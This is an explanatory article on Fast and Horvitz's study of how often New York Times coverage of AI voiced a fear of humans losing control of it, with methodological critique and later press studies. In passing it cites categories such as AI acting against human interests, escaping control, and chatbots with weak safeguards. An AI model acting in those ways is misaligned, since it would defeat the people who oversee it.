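# Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's findings on rising concern about losing control of AI

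## How the study measured fears about AI in the New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) found that the share of New York Times articles about artificial intelligence (AI) that raised the fear of humans losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and 2016. Worries about AI's ethics and its effect on jobs also grew, as did hopes for AI in healthcare and education.

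Ethan Fast did his doctorate at Stanford University. Eric Horvitz, then at Microsoft Research and now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had spent years organising expert discussions of how AI would affect society. They wanted to track public concern for two reasons. First, fears about a technology can lead to regulations, which can have serious effects. They pointed to recent calls for governments to regulate AI before it threatened humanity's existence, and to reports of racial bias in algorithms. Second, when the public expects far more than a field can deliver, disappointment follows. This had happened to AI in the late 1980s, when interest and funding collapsed in what researchers call an "AI winter".

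Fast and Horvitz cited *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) on regulation. It was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that Horvitz had founded. Its expert panel warned that misunderstanding of AI, "especially against a background of scare-mongering", could fuel opposition to technologies that might benefit everyone.

The few opinion polls on AI were recent and had not been repeated, so Fast and Horvitz could not use them to track how these fears had changed. Instead, they used the New York Times, whose archive goes back decades, as a stand-in for public opinion, and checked one of their trends against posts on the discussion site Reddit.

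### Where the list of concerns came from

As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, Horvitz convened a panel in 2008 on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Its 25 members worked in three groups and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. According to AAAI, the panel's tasks included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The later study's best-known label has nearly the same wording.

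Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about a large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion" in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The group that looked at popular fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave. Some members also thought that concern was growing among the general population, but they had no count to support that impression.

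The New York Times covered the meeting in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), which opened with a robot that recharges itself, computer viruses that nobody can stop, and Predator drones. Its second paragraph described scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI who were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. It mentioned only further down that they generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, complained that the front-page story read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". Fast and Horvitz later used the article's second paragraph as their example of the loss-of-control concern. Horvitz's own panel therefore helped to supply that category and generated some of the coverage that the study counted.

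The other source for the list was the One Hundred Year Study itself, which commissions a review of AI and its effects every five years. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) set out topics for the study, including loss of control, ethics, the economics of work, and warfare. He asked how popular media feed fears of superintelligence, and whether anxiety about losing control might slow or stop valuable research. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) observed that discussion of AI had "jumped into the public eye", and that several prominent people had spoken of a threat to humanity.

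Fast and Horvitz write that they "took inspiration" from the two projects, but do not say where each label came from. Some topics in Horvitz's memo, including privacy, the manipulation of voters and criminal uses of AI, did not become labels. An article about AI surveillance could be rated pessimistic in the study's general measure of attitude, but there was no label for its specific concern. The study therefore can't show whether fears of that kind rose faster or slower than the fear of losing control.

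### What counted as a concern

The study had seven concerns, each with a short definition and an example or two.

| Concern | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Humans lose control of powerful AI systems" | Skynet, the defence network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films; the film *Ex Machina*, in which a humanoid robot escapes its maker |
| Absence of appropriate ethics | "AI lacks ethical reasoning, leading to negative outcomes" | People lose their lives |
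| Negative impact on work | "AI displaces human jobs" | Blue-collar workers lose jobs on a large scale |
| Military applications | AI kills people, or leads to instability and warfare, through military uses | Robotic soldiers, killer drones |
| Lack of progress | The field advances "more slowly than expected" | Disappointments like those behind an AI winter |
| Harmful singularity | "The singularity harms humanity" | Machines replace or kill humans |
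| Harmful merging | "Humans merge with AI in a negative way" | Cyborg soldiers |

The singularity is a hypothetical moment when people create machines smarter than themselves and change becomes too fast to predict. Unlike the other concerns in the list, lack of progress is a worry that AI will do too little.

Four of the seven concerns can involve AI killing people, and these concerns can overlap. Skynet, the study's own example of loss of control, is a military system. Another example of the overlap is a New York Times column that Fast and Horvitz quote, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence is real threat to human race*. The columnist says Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking worry about AI because machines that make human-like decisions "don't have morality", and because machines as intelligent as humans will build still smarter ones, at which point things could "spiral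 out of control". The columnist then discusses the military, quoting a Human Rights Watch researcher who says that machines without morality should not have the power to kill.

The missing morality fits absence of appropriate ethics. Machines that build smarter machines and escape control fit both loss of control and the harmful singularity. The arms race fits military applications, and the researcher's remark brings in ethics again. A reader of the whole passage could reasonably tick all four concerns, which the study allowed because each was a separate yes-or-no question. When several of these concerns rise together, some of the rise may therefore come from the same articles. Fast and Horvitz themselves attribute the growth in ethical concern partly to "similar existential worries".

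The study tracked eight hopes about AI. Five were for better education, transport, healthcare, decisions and entertainment. The other three were positive counterparts to concerns: AI that makes work easier or unnecessary, a singularity that benefits humanity, and a beneficial merging of people with machines, such as robotic limbs for disabled people.

### From three million articles to a yearly percentage

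Fast and Horvitz began with every article the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in all. They took each day's listings from the newspaper's public database and downloaded the full texts.

Fast and Horvitz then split the articles into paragraphs. Paying people to read whole articles would have cost too much, and readers of a long text tend to miss the relevant passage. Single sentences, however, can leave out necessary context. One of the paper's examples is a warning that an association with weaponry could set off a backlash against "its" advancement. Readers need the previous sentence to know that "it" is AI.

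Tens of millions of paragraphs were still far too many, so Fast and Horvitz kept only those containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They included "robot" to capture more paragraphs, since a later step would remove irrelevant ones. The filter left more than 8,000.

Later steps could not recover paragraphs that the filter had missed. The phrase "spiral out of control" appears in two paragraphs of the column about Musk and Hawking, but neither contains any of the search terms. One has "artificially intelligent machines" and the other has "superintelligence". If the original had the same paragraph breaks as the reprints, the study's readers never saw the column's two plainest statements of the fear, though they would have seen others, including one about a medical robot that decides to cure cancer by exterminating people prone to it. The New York Times also tends to print "A.I."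 with full stops, as it did in the 2009 story, and Fast and Horvitz do not mention whether their search for "AI" caught that spelling.

Next came the reading. Fast and Horvitz hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and restricted the job to those with its "Masters" qualification. Three workers read each paragraph independently, for 15 cents a reading and $3,825 in all. Each worker

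- rated the paragraph's attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale, from pessimistic to optimistic;
- answered yes or no for every hope and concern;
- rated how closely the paragraph related to AI, again on five points.

Workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph had to do with AI, and 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz don't report an agreement rate for the hopes and concerns.

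A paragraph counted as being about AI if its average relevance rating was above 3, the middle of the scale. An article with at least one such paragraph was an AI article. It expressed a concern if at least one of its paragraphs carried that label, and it counted once for that concern however many paragraphs did. Fast and Horvitz then grouped the articles by year and calculated, for each concern:

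share of AI articles = 100 × (the year's AI articles that express the concern) ÷ (all the year's AI articles)

If 10 of a year's 200 AI articles express a fear of losing control, the share is 5%. If the newspaper prints 400 AI articles the next year and 20 express the fear, the share is still 5%, although the number of articles expressing it has doubled. Measuring the share separates changes in what journalists write about AI from changes in how much they write about it. The shares for different concerns need not add up to 100%, because one article can express several.

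Because one paragraph is enough to label an article, an article with ten paragraphs about AI has more chances to receive a label than an article with one. If coverage of AI grew more detailed over the years, the shares of articles labelled with many of the hopes and concerns would have risen for that reason alone. Fast and Horvitz do not report how many AI paragraphs a typical article had.

### The one-vote rule

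The three workers who labeled each paragraph often disagreed about whether it expressed a given concern, so Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if at least one worker marked it.

Fast and Horvitz based this on a test with one concern, military applications. They read every paragraph that at least one worker had marked with that concern and judged for themselves whether it was present. For each possible rule, they could then calculate precision, the fraction of labelled paragraphs that contain the concern, and recall, the fraction of paragraphs containing the concern that get the label. The last two columns below show what these results would mean for 100 paragraphs with at least one vote.

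| Votes required | Precision | Recall | Paragraphs kept | Of these, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 1.00 | 100 | 81 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.59 | about 48 | about 48 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.18 | about 15 | about 15 |

Of the 100 paragraphs, 81 express the concern and 19 do not. Requiring two votes removes all 19 mistakes but also 33 real cases, leaving about 48 paragraphs (59% of the 81). Requiring all three votes leaves about 15. About 52 of the 100 paragraphs got a vote from only one worker, and only about 63% of those express the concern.

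Fast and Horvitz chose to count some passages wrongly rather than miss real mentions because they had little data. They found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years of the New York Times, fewer than eight a year on average. A stricter rule could have left too few to show a trend.

The recall of 1.00 in the top row is higher than true recall, as Fast and Horvitz acknowledge in a footnote. They checked only paragraphs that had at least one vote, so the calculation left out any paragraph that all three workers had missed, and the one-vote rule was bound to score 1.00.

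The votes give a rough idea of how many real cases the readers missed. Of the 81 real cases found, about 33 had one vote, 33 had two and 15 had three. Three independent readers would produce roughly that pattern if each spotted a real case slightly more than half the time. All three would then miss about one case in ten, so recall among the filtered paragraphs would be about 0.9. True recall is probably lower, because some paragraphs are subtler than others and all three readers tend to miss the same ones.

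It is harder to say how well the military test's results apply to loss of control. Deciding whether a paragraph describes humans losing control of a powerful system, or just a machine that malfunctions, takes more judgement than recognising killer drones, so I'd expect more errors than the military test found. Errors that stay constant over the years would do little damage to a trend, and false labels spread evenly across all years would, if anything, make a rise look proportionally smaller. It would be more serious if workers found the concern easier to see, or to imagine, in recent articles than in old ones, and a test that pools all thirty years can't detect that. Fast and Horvitz (2023), in *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, have since released their dataset, so others can check whether this happened.

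## What the newspaper counts show about fears and hopes

The New York Times wrote about AI far more often in 2016 than in the 1980s, and a larger share of its AI articles raised the fear of losing control. These two increases are easy to confuse because either one alone would have produced more articles raising that fear.

### Two rises

Until late 2009, roughly 5 to 10 of every 10,000 articles in the newspaper were AI articles. The share fell as the AI winter set in and was lowest in 1995. It began to climb steeply in late 2009 and reached about 25 in 10,000 by 2016. Fast wrote in a blog post about the study that the 2016 figure was more than four times the 2009 figure.

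Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles expressing concern about loss of control also rose, to more than three times its 1980s level.

Multiplying the two increases gives a rough estimate of how much more often the fear appeared in the newspaper as a whole. Suppose that 4% of AI articles raised it in the 1980s and 12% did in 2016. If AI articles rose from 10 to 25 in every 10,000, those raising the fear rose from 0.4 to 3, or 7.5 times as many. If AI articles started at only 5 in every 10,000, the increase is fifteenfold. This calculation is an illustration, not a result of the study, and the 4% is invented, but any starting share that triples gives the same range. Much of the overall increase comes from the newspaper publishing more about AI.

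Fast and Horvitz call the reason for the climb "unclear". They note that it followed a revival of neural networks, programs that learn from examples, in language and perception, as well as the front-page story about Horvitz's panel. One story might prompt a few others, but it can hardly explain a climb that lasted almost seven years. Better technology is a more plausible cause, since journalists kept having new developments to report, such as the quiz-show victory of IBM's Watson computer in 2011 and the arrival of self-driving cars. Still, the only evidence for either cause is the timing.

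A change in vocabulary may also have inflated the rise in coverage. The study relied on search terms, and many researchers avoided the name "artificial intelligence" during the AI winter. Companies later revived it for work they had been calling "big data" or "machine learning", so the search might have missed an article about such software in 2005 but found a similar one in 2015. This is a poor explanation for the rise in fear, because most relabelled business stories would have nothing to do with losing control and would lower the share of coverage expressing that fear.

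Fast and Horvitz also calculated how strongly the keywords that the newspaper attaches to its articles were associated with AI articles in each period. The associated keywords included "space weapons" in the late 1980s, "chess" in the late 1990s, "drones" and "vacuum cleaners" in the early 2000s, and "driverless vehicles", "start-ups" and "doomsday" from 2010 to 2015. "Doomsday" fits the rise in fear, but a keyword could be included on the basis of as few as two AI articles.

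### Which concerns grew

The study charted sixteen themes: seven concerns, eight hopes, and the appearance of AI in fiction. Fast and Horvitz described the direction of most of these trends but gave the size of only one.

| Theme | Change as a share of AI articles |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | More than triple its 1980s level |
| Absence of appropriate ethics | Up |
| Negative impact on work | Up sharply in recent years |
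| Military applications | Up, according to the blog post; no size given |
| Lack of progress | Down from a peak in 1988, with a recent uptick |
| Harmful singularity; harmful merging | Charted without comment |
| Better healthcare | Up |
| Better education | Up |
| Beneficial merging | Up |
| Easier or unnecessary work | Down |
| Better transport, decisions and entertainment; beneficial singularity | Charted without comment |
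| AI in fiction | Up |

Fast and Horvitz's 2009 example of loss of control involves systems that do work ranging "from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone". This category therefore covered ordinary software that people might lose control of, as well as the superintelligent machines of science fiction.

The loss-of-control category also covered science fiction, as its examples of Skynet and *Ex Machina* show, and AI in fiction became more common over the same period. A review of a film about a murderous robot could therefore count as an expression of the fear. Fast and Horvitz do not report how many of the loss-of-control articles were about films and books, so some of the rise may reflect what was in cinemas. The keyword data are evidence against this, since the association between AI and "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, well before the fear became common.

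Fast's post attributes the growth in ethical concern both to the existential worries in the column about Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking and to a more practical problem, the decisions that self-driving cars must make. A car that has to choose whom to endanger can raise an ethical problem even when it is under control and working as its makers intended. The single ethics label covers both kinds of worry, so it can't show how much of the growth came from each.

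The change in attitudes to work is easier to interpret than the rise in concern about loss of control, because the study had labels for both a fear and a hope about work. The fear that AI would take people's jobs rose sharply, while the hope that it would make work easier or unnecessary became less common. If journalists had only become more interested in work, both labels should have risen. The study had no matching hope for loss of control, so the rise in that label could mean that journalists took the danger more seriously, or that they discussed the control of AI more often and from every side.

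Worry about jobs is older than the study's main data. Fast and Horvitz also collected abstracts of the newspaper's articles from 1956 to 1986. Only 40 mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. Both numbers were too small for a graph. Fast and Horvitz read these abstracts and found that early coverage of robots was mostly about missiles and then about space. The first article expressing worry that AI would take people's jobs appeared in the early 1980s. The first report of a death caused by a robot, whose arm killed a factory worker, appeared in the same period.

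Concern about lack of progress moved in the opposite direction. It peaked in 1988, when an article about a change of chief executive at Symbolics, a maker of computers for AI research, described an industry in "retrenchment" because its machines had not lived up to its promises. The concern has since declined, apart from a recent uptick, and many of the recent articles with this label look back on earlier disappointments. An article that recalls the AI winter to show how far the field has come could receive the same label as one that says progress has stalled. Similarly, an article that mentions loss of control only to dismiss the fear still counts towards that concern.

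### The uncertain trend in military fears

Fast and Horvitz don't state in the paper's abstract or text whether concern about military uses rose or fell; they show it only as a line in a chart. In his post, Fast lists it with jobs among the "growing concerns" but gives no figure. He argues that both are "grounded in immediate questions" and should perhaps shape policy more directly.

A rise in fears of military AI could not be assumed, because military AI was already in the news at the start of the period studied. The study quotes a 1986 article about parallel computing as a possible key to President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme, though that article may not have expressed a fear of military AI.

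Two later studies give some support for growth in the mid-2010s. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched American news from 2012 to 2020 for several ways of talking about AI. Their "Killer Robots" frame, about weapons that choose and attack targets without supervision, peaked in 2015 as a share of articles mentioning AI. They link the peak to a campaign to ban such weapons. The New York Times used the frame more than any other outlet they list, 121 times out of 480. However, their search terms included "threat to humanity" and "existential risk", so they also picked up articles about losing control of AI in general.

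*Where exactly between utopia and dystopia* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) found that the number of military articles about AI and automation in The New York Times and The Washington Post had increased slightly since 2014. This is weaker support than it may seem, because total coverage was growing quickly and the military share of it may have fallen.

### How hope grew alongside fear

Hopes for AI in healthcare rose over the same thirty years. Fast and Horvitz describe hopes that AI would help care for patients, citing a 2003 article about research on systems that could tell whether a person with Alzheimer's disease had remembered to drink during the day. They also describe hopes that it would help with diagnosis and the search for cures, as when Watson helped doctors in a research project at the Cleveland Clinic after its quiz-show win. Hopes for education, such as automatic tutoring,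 also grew, as did a positive view of merging people with machines.

These hopes were mostly about particular tasks, and the articles describe a patient, a problem and a machine that might help. The example of loss of control describes a debate about research that might lead to it, not a particular system that had already escaped control. Fear can therefore spread through the press without a new accident, though hopes for healthcare can also go well beyond what doctors actually have.

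Throughout the period, optimistic AI articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. Fast and Horvitz counted an article as optimistic if its average rating was above the middle of the five-point scale, and as pessimistic if it was below. They write that the two "remained balanced", meaning that the ratio between them stayed fairly steady.

Tone held steady while the fear of losing control more than tripled, partly because concern about slow progress declined. Suppose that of 100 AI articles from the late 1980s, 65 are optimistic and 26 are pessimistic. Ten of the pessimistic articles express concern about slow progress, and three express fear of losing control. In a later 100, three express concern about slow progress and ten express fear of losing control, with everything else unchanged. The fear has more than tripled, but the ratio of optimistic to pessimistic articles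 is still 2.5 to one. These numbers are invented, but the study did find both trends.

An article can also contain both hope and fear. The 2009 story in The New York Times opened with alarm, then discussed threats to jobs. Near the end, Horvitz said he was hopeful that AI research would benefit people, and described a program he had designed that asks patients about their symptoms and responds with empathy. The story could add to the counts for loss of control, jobs and healthcare at once, but it could have only one overall tone.

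Newspaper articles about AI commonly mention both benefits and risks. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) read a sample of 399 articles published by five newspapers between 2009 and 2018. They found that 53% mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 48% at least one risk. About a quarter mentioned both, so roughly half of the articles that mentioned a risk also mentioned a benefit.

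Newspapers seem to have stayed optimistic about AI while their coverage of technology in general became less positive, which suggests that the optimism was not just the press's usual attitude to new technology. ITIF (2017), a technology policy think tank, examined 250 articles about technology in general from The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. It coded 15 of the 25 articles from 1986 as unequivocally positive, but only 4 of the 25 from 2013. The comparison with AI coverage is loose, since an article can lean towards optimism without being unequivocally positive, and 25 articles a year is a very small sample.

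### How strong the trend is

The 231 paragraphs marked for loss of control are a small sample for a thirty-year trend. They may come from even fewer articles, and the one-vote rule probably led to some paragraphs being marked by mistake.

The yearly shares are least reliable in the early years, when there were few AI articles. Three million articles over thirty years is about 100,000 a year, and at 5 to 10 in 10,000, that makes 50 to 100 AI articles a year. If two articles in a year with 60 raise the fear of losing control, the share is 3.3%. A third would increase it by half, to 5%. One reader's doubtful judgment about one paragraph could therefore produce a visible jump in the chart.

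Fast and Horvitz acknowledge that "some data are sparse" but give no margins of error. Pooling several years helps, and their comparison with "the 1980s" presumably does this, though they don't give the calculation. If 8 of 240 AI articles from 1986 to 1989 raised the fear of losing control, and 25 of 250 did in a recent period, the share would have tripled from 3.3% to 10%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase would be about 1.4 to 6.5 times. With these numbers, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the rise, but "more than triple" would be a rough estimate of its size. An accurate interval would be wider because articles are not independent. When a famous person calls AI a threat, several journalists may write about it in the same month.

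With sixteen themes, some covered by few articles, a few would show large changes by chance, and the most striking change tends to get the attention. Fast called the growth in the fear of losing control "perhaps our most surprising finding". Concern about ethics rose too, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two labels overlap.

Part of the increase in concern about losing control of AI may also be a recovery from an unusually low starting point. The full-text data begin in 1986, so "the 1980s" means just four years, most of them in an AI winter. Journalists were then writing about companies that could not make their machines recognise objects, and few people worry about losing control of a technology that barely works. There are too few earlier abstracts to test whether the fear had been more common before.

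## What later studies of the press found

The New York Times series ended in June 2016, and nobody appears to have extended it, although Fast and Horvitz suggested that their labelled paragraphs could train a program to track the same hopes and fears in new articles. It is therefore unclear whether the share of the newspaper's AI articles that raise concerns about loss of control has since risen further, levelled off or fallen.

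Two later projects cover the New York Times over several years, but neither fills this gap. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for recurring themes in 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024. They pooled many newspapers and identified themes from statistical patterns in the wording, rather than checking whether each article raised a particular fear. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on the New York Times, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian one from June 2020 to September 2023. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme in all three. Existential fears were therefore still appearing in the New York Times, but "common" cannot be compared with an earlier rate.

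Other researchers have counted more precisely, mostly in other outlets. They found that the press wrote far more about AI and its dangers after 2016, especially once OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their evidence is much weaker on whether fear of losing control took up a growing share of that coverage.

### More coverage of AI and more talk of risk

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles with AI as a main subject in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The number began to climb around 2016, peaked in 2019, dipped for a few years and rose sharply in 2023. Fast and Horvitz had found coverage rising since late 2009, probably because they counted any article with at least one paragraph about AI.

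The closest thing to a yearly series on AI risk after 2016 covers articles in The Wall Street Journal. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 of the newspaper's articles from 2016 to 2025 for those with at least one AI term, such as "machine learning", and at least one risk term, such as "threat" or "crisis". Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022.

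This is a share of all the newspaper's articles, not of its AI articles, so much of the rise may reflect more coverage of AI.

Risk words are also common in a financial newspaper, and an article can mention AI in one paragraph and an unrelated currency crisis in another. Shen sorted the articles into 18 themes and checked whether the 20 most typical articles in each actually discussed harm from AI. Shen dropped the four themes with three or fewer such articles and kept the other 14, using a threshold of only five out of 20.

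Shen then matched those 14 themes to a standard list of AI risks. The category for unsafe and failing AI systems, which includes loss of control, received no weight. Yet one article in the sample had a headline about a "Godfather of AI" who was worried about human extinction, so the Journal did not ignore the subject. Broad themes such as employment or cybersecurity can easily hide a rarer concern.

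### Before and after ChatGPT

In the year before ChatGPT, three major American newspapers rarely raised fears of powerful AI. Vicsek and her co-authors had three graduate students read 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022: 60 from the New York Times, 48 from The Washington Post and 100 from The Wall Street Journal. All had AI in the title or first paragraph. The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only 9%, about 19 articles, mentioned "Unforeseen risk, or run-away train", the coding category closest to loss of control. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared. Just five mentioned massive job losses, a worry that had grown sharply in the New York Times by 2016.

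Vicsek and colleagues also found less optimism in the New York Times than Fast and Horvitz had. Drawbacks outweighed benefits in 43% of its articles, and the reverse was true in 38%, whereas Fast and Horvitz had found two or three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one. But Fast and Horvitz asked readers about an article's attitude to the *future* of AI, while Vicsek and colleagues also counted the failings of existing products. They found that articles about the future tended to be more favourable than those about the present, so both results could be right even if the newspaper's outlook had not changed.

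ChatGPT changed the coverage quickly. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, Forbes and The Times of India. The articles date from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. They left out sites that require a subscription, such as the New York Times.

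They used software to tag the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. They then picked out the tags related to danger, including crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles with at least one such tag rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, while the average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. These figures imply that the number of articles with danger-related language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Most of that increase came from the growth in coverage, as it did in the New York Times before 2016.

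The later articles also mentioned AI more often, an average of 11.8 times compared with 8.8, which gave each one more chances to contain a sentence about danger. This can't be the whole explanation, because danger-related tags also rose as a share of all tags, from 1.76% to 2.19%. The share of tags for warnings roughly tripled.

Because a sentence about danger can present AI as the protector, as when software detects fraud, Ryazanov and colleagues drew 200 danger-related sentences from each period, and two people coded them by hand. One coder judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses, such as convincing email scams and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences. Some of these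 threats may have involved losing control of AI, but the researchers did not count that fear separately.

The mix of sites also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from before the launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little about AI until then. If these sites wrote more anxiously than those that had long covered AI, the average tone would have become more anxious even if no site had changed its own. The change in mix probably explains only part of the hand-coded shift, because that shift is so large.

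### How often the press raised existential risk

The largest count of existential fears covers the years around ChatGPT's release. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries had published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list the harms in each article and sort them into categories. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles. Of these,

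- 50.6% raised societal risks, a group that includes economic risks such as job losses (about 25%) and deception (18.5%);
- 32.9% raised legal and rights-related risks, such as loss of privacy;
- 7.2% raised existential risks.

The existential category includes human extinction, AI that acts against human interests, and loss of control that leads to war. It excludes some cases that would fit Fast and Horvitz's loss-of-control label, which could cover any powerful system that escaped its operators. For example, if AI made financial markets too complex for anyone to control, Allaham and colleagues counted this as an economic risk.

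GPT-4o sorted the harms only moderately well. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand, and the model scored an average of 0.60 out of 1 against their labels on a measure that combines precision and recall. It did better on existential risks, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95. If those rates held throughout, the true share would be a little under 6%, though the test included only 38 harms that the researchers had labelled existential. The instructions printed in the paper, however, define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, in nearly the same words as the ethics category. Either this is a printing error or the model sorted by the category's name rather than its definition.

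The same team's other paper shows how much the figures depend on the choice of category. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a similar collection of articles from the same period, but sorted the harms with the list of risks that Shen later used. Its category for AI safety, failures and limitations appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, while existential risks appeared in 6.7% of the North American ones in the first paper. The broader category includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as machines that might wipe out humanity. Within that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote more about weak safeguards and right-leaning ones more about catastrophe.

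### Why these figures do not continue the series

The 7.2% figure is not directly comparable with Fast and Horvitz's percentages, because it is a share of articles that report a harm, while theirs are shares of all AI articles, including positive ones. The 7.2% represents about 1,180 articles, which make up only 2.8% of everything Allaham and colleagues collected.

The share of harm-reporting articles that raise existential risk can also change for reasons unrelated to fear of it. Suppose 100 articles report harms one year, and seven of them raise existential risk. The next year, the press publishes the same coverage plus 100 articles about deepfake scams. The share falls from 7% to 3.5%, although just as many articles discuss existential risk.

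Even the 2.8% figure doesn't belong on the chart, because Allaham and colleagues searched for 41 terms, including "virtual reality" and "weapons system", and so collected articles that Fast and Horvitz would not have counted as being about AI. They also failed to retrieve most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls. The other figures have similar problems.

| Source | Figure | Percentage of what | What counted |
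|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | More than tripled, 1980s to 2016 | New York Times articles with at least one paragraph about AI | Humans losing control of powerful AI |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 9%, 2021–22 | Articles mainly about AI in three American newspapers | Unforeseen or runaway risks |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 37.7% to 44.8%, 2022–23 | Articles mentioning AI on 18 free news sites | Danger-related language near a mention of AI |
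| Allaham and colleagues, existential risks | 7.2%, 2022–24 | Articles reporting a harm of AI, 27 countries | Extinction, loss of control, AI acting against human interests |
| Allaham and colleagues, safety and failures | 20.0%, 2022–24 | American articles reporting a harm of AI | Anything from unreliable chatbots to catastrophe |
| Shen | 0.31% to 7.70%, 2016–25 | All Wall Street Journal articles | An AI word and a risk word |

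A proper extension of the study would need New York Times articles from after June 2016, the same definition of loss of control and the same rule for deciding what counts as an AI article. The new labellers, whether paid readers or a language model, would also have to relabel some of the old articles, because more attentive labellers could record a rise in concern even if the newspaper's coverage had not changed.

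### The negativity of North American news

All but one of the figures for loss of control, or something close to it, come wholly or largely from American newspapers and news sites, whose coverage of many other subjects is also gloomy. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They also took 4,000 articles that their search for "AI" had turned up but that were mainly about something else, such as Air India. They used two language models to rate the tone of each article and state its lesson.

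An estimated 33.1% of North American articles about AI had a negative tone, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 40.8% of North American articles on other subjects were negative, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere, so AI coverage was fairly mild by the region's standards.

North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson about AI, such as one about risk, regulation or harm. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how positive or negative the articles were, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. About two-thirds of the extra caution was therefore associated with the generally more negative tone of the region's journalism.

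The adjustment for tone may remove too much. An article about machines escaping human control is likely to sound negative because of its subject, so removing the tone also removes some of the concern about AI. The articles on other subjects are better evidence of general negativity in the press, since AI has little effect on their tone, but they are not a random sample of the news.

This matters to anyone who uses one American newspaper to measure fear of AI. If a tenth of its AI articles in a given year warn of losing control, part of that share may reflect how American journalists write about everything. A newspaper in Delhi or Dubai might cover the same events with fewer warnings. The same objection applies to the 9% that Vicsek and colleagues found.

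A newspaper's negativity distorts a rise within that paper less, because a constant habit affects the early years as much as the late ones. If the New York Times's negativity doubled the share of articles that mention loss of control, a rise from 2% to 6% would become a rise from 4% to 12%, and the share would triple either way.

The objection would apply again if the New York Times had become more negative in general between 1986 and 2016. ITIF's small sample offers weak evidence of such a change in the American press, but the tone of the Times's AI articles stayed steady. Worry about slow progress in AI also declined, when it should have risen if the paper had become gloomier about everything.

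## Whether press coverage reflects what the public fears

Fast and Horvitz counted newspaper articles, but they thought the growing worry about control and ethics in those articles suggested "an increase in public belief" that dangerous AI might soon be possible.

That conclusion holds only if concern in the newspaper and concern among the public rise and fall together. They might, because journalists write about what already worries their readers, or because readers pick up worries from what they read. But a journalist may report a warning from Elon Musk simply because he is famous, and the warning may not worry readers.

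### The test on Reddit

Fast and Horvitz checked the loss-of-control trend against posts on Reddit. They trained a program on the paragraphs that paid readers had labelled, so that it could recognise fear of losing control of AI from the words in a text. The program gave each word a score, higher if the word was frequent in that text and rare in others. It then used logistic regression to combine the scores into a probability that the text expressed the fear.

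Fast and Horvitz ran the program on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence" and counted those it gave a probability above 0.9 of expressing fear of losing control of AI. In a check on 100 posts, precision was 0.8, so about one in five of the posts it picked out did not express the fear. The share of posts expressing it rose much as the newspaper's share did over those years.

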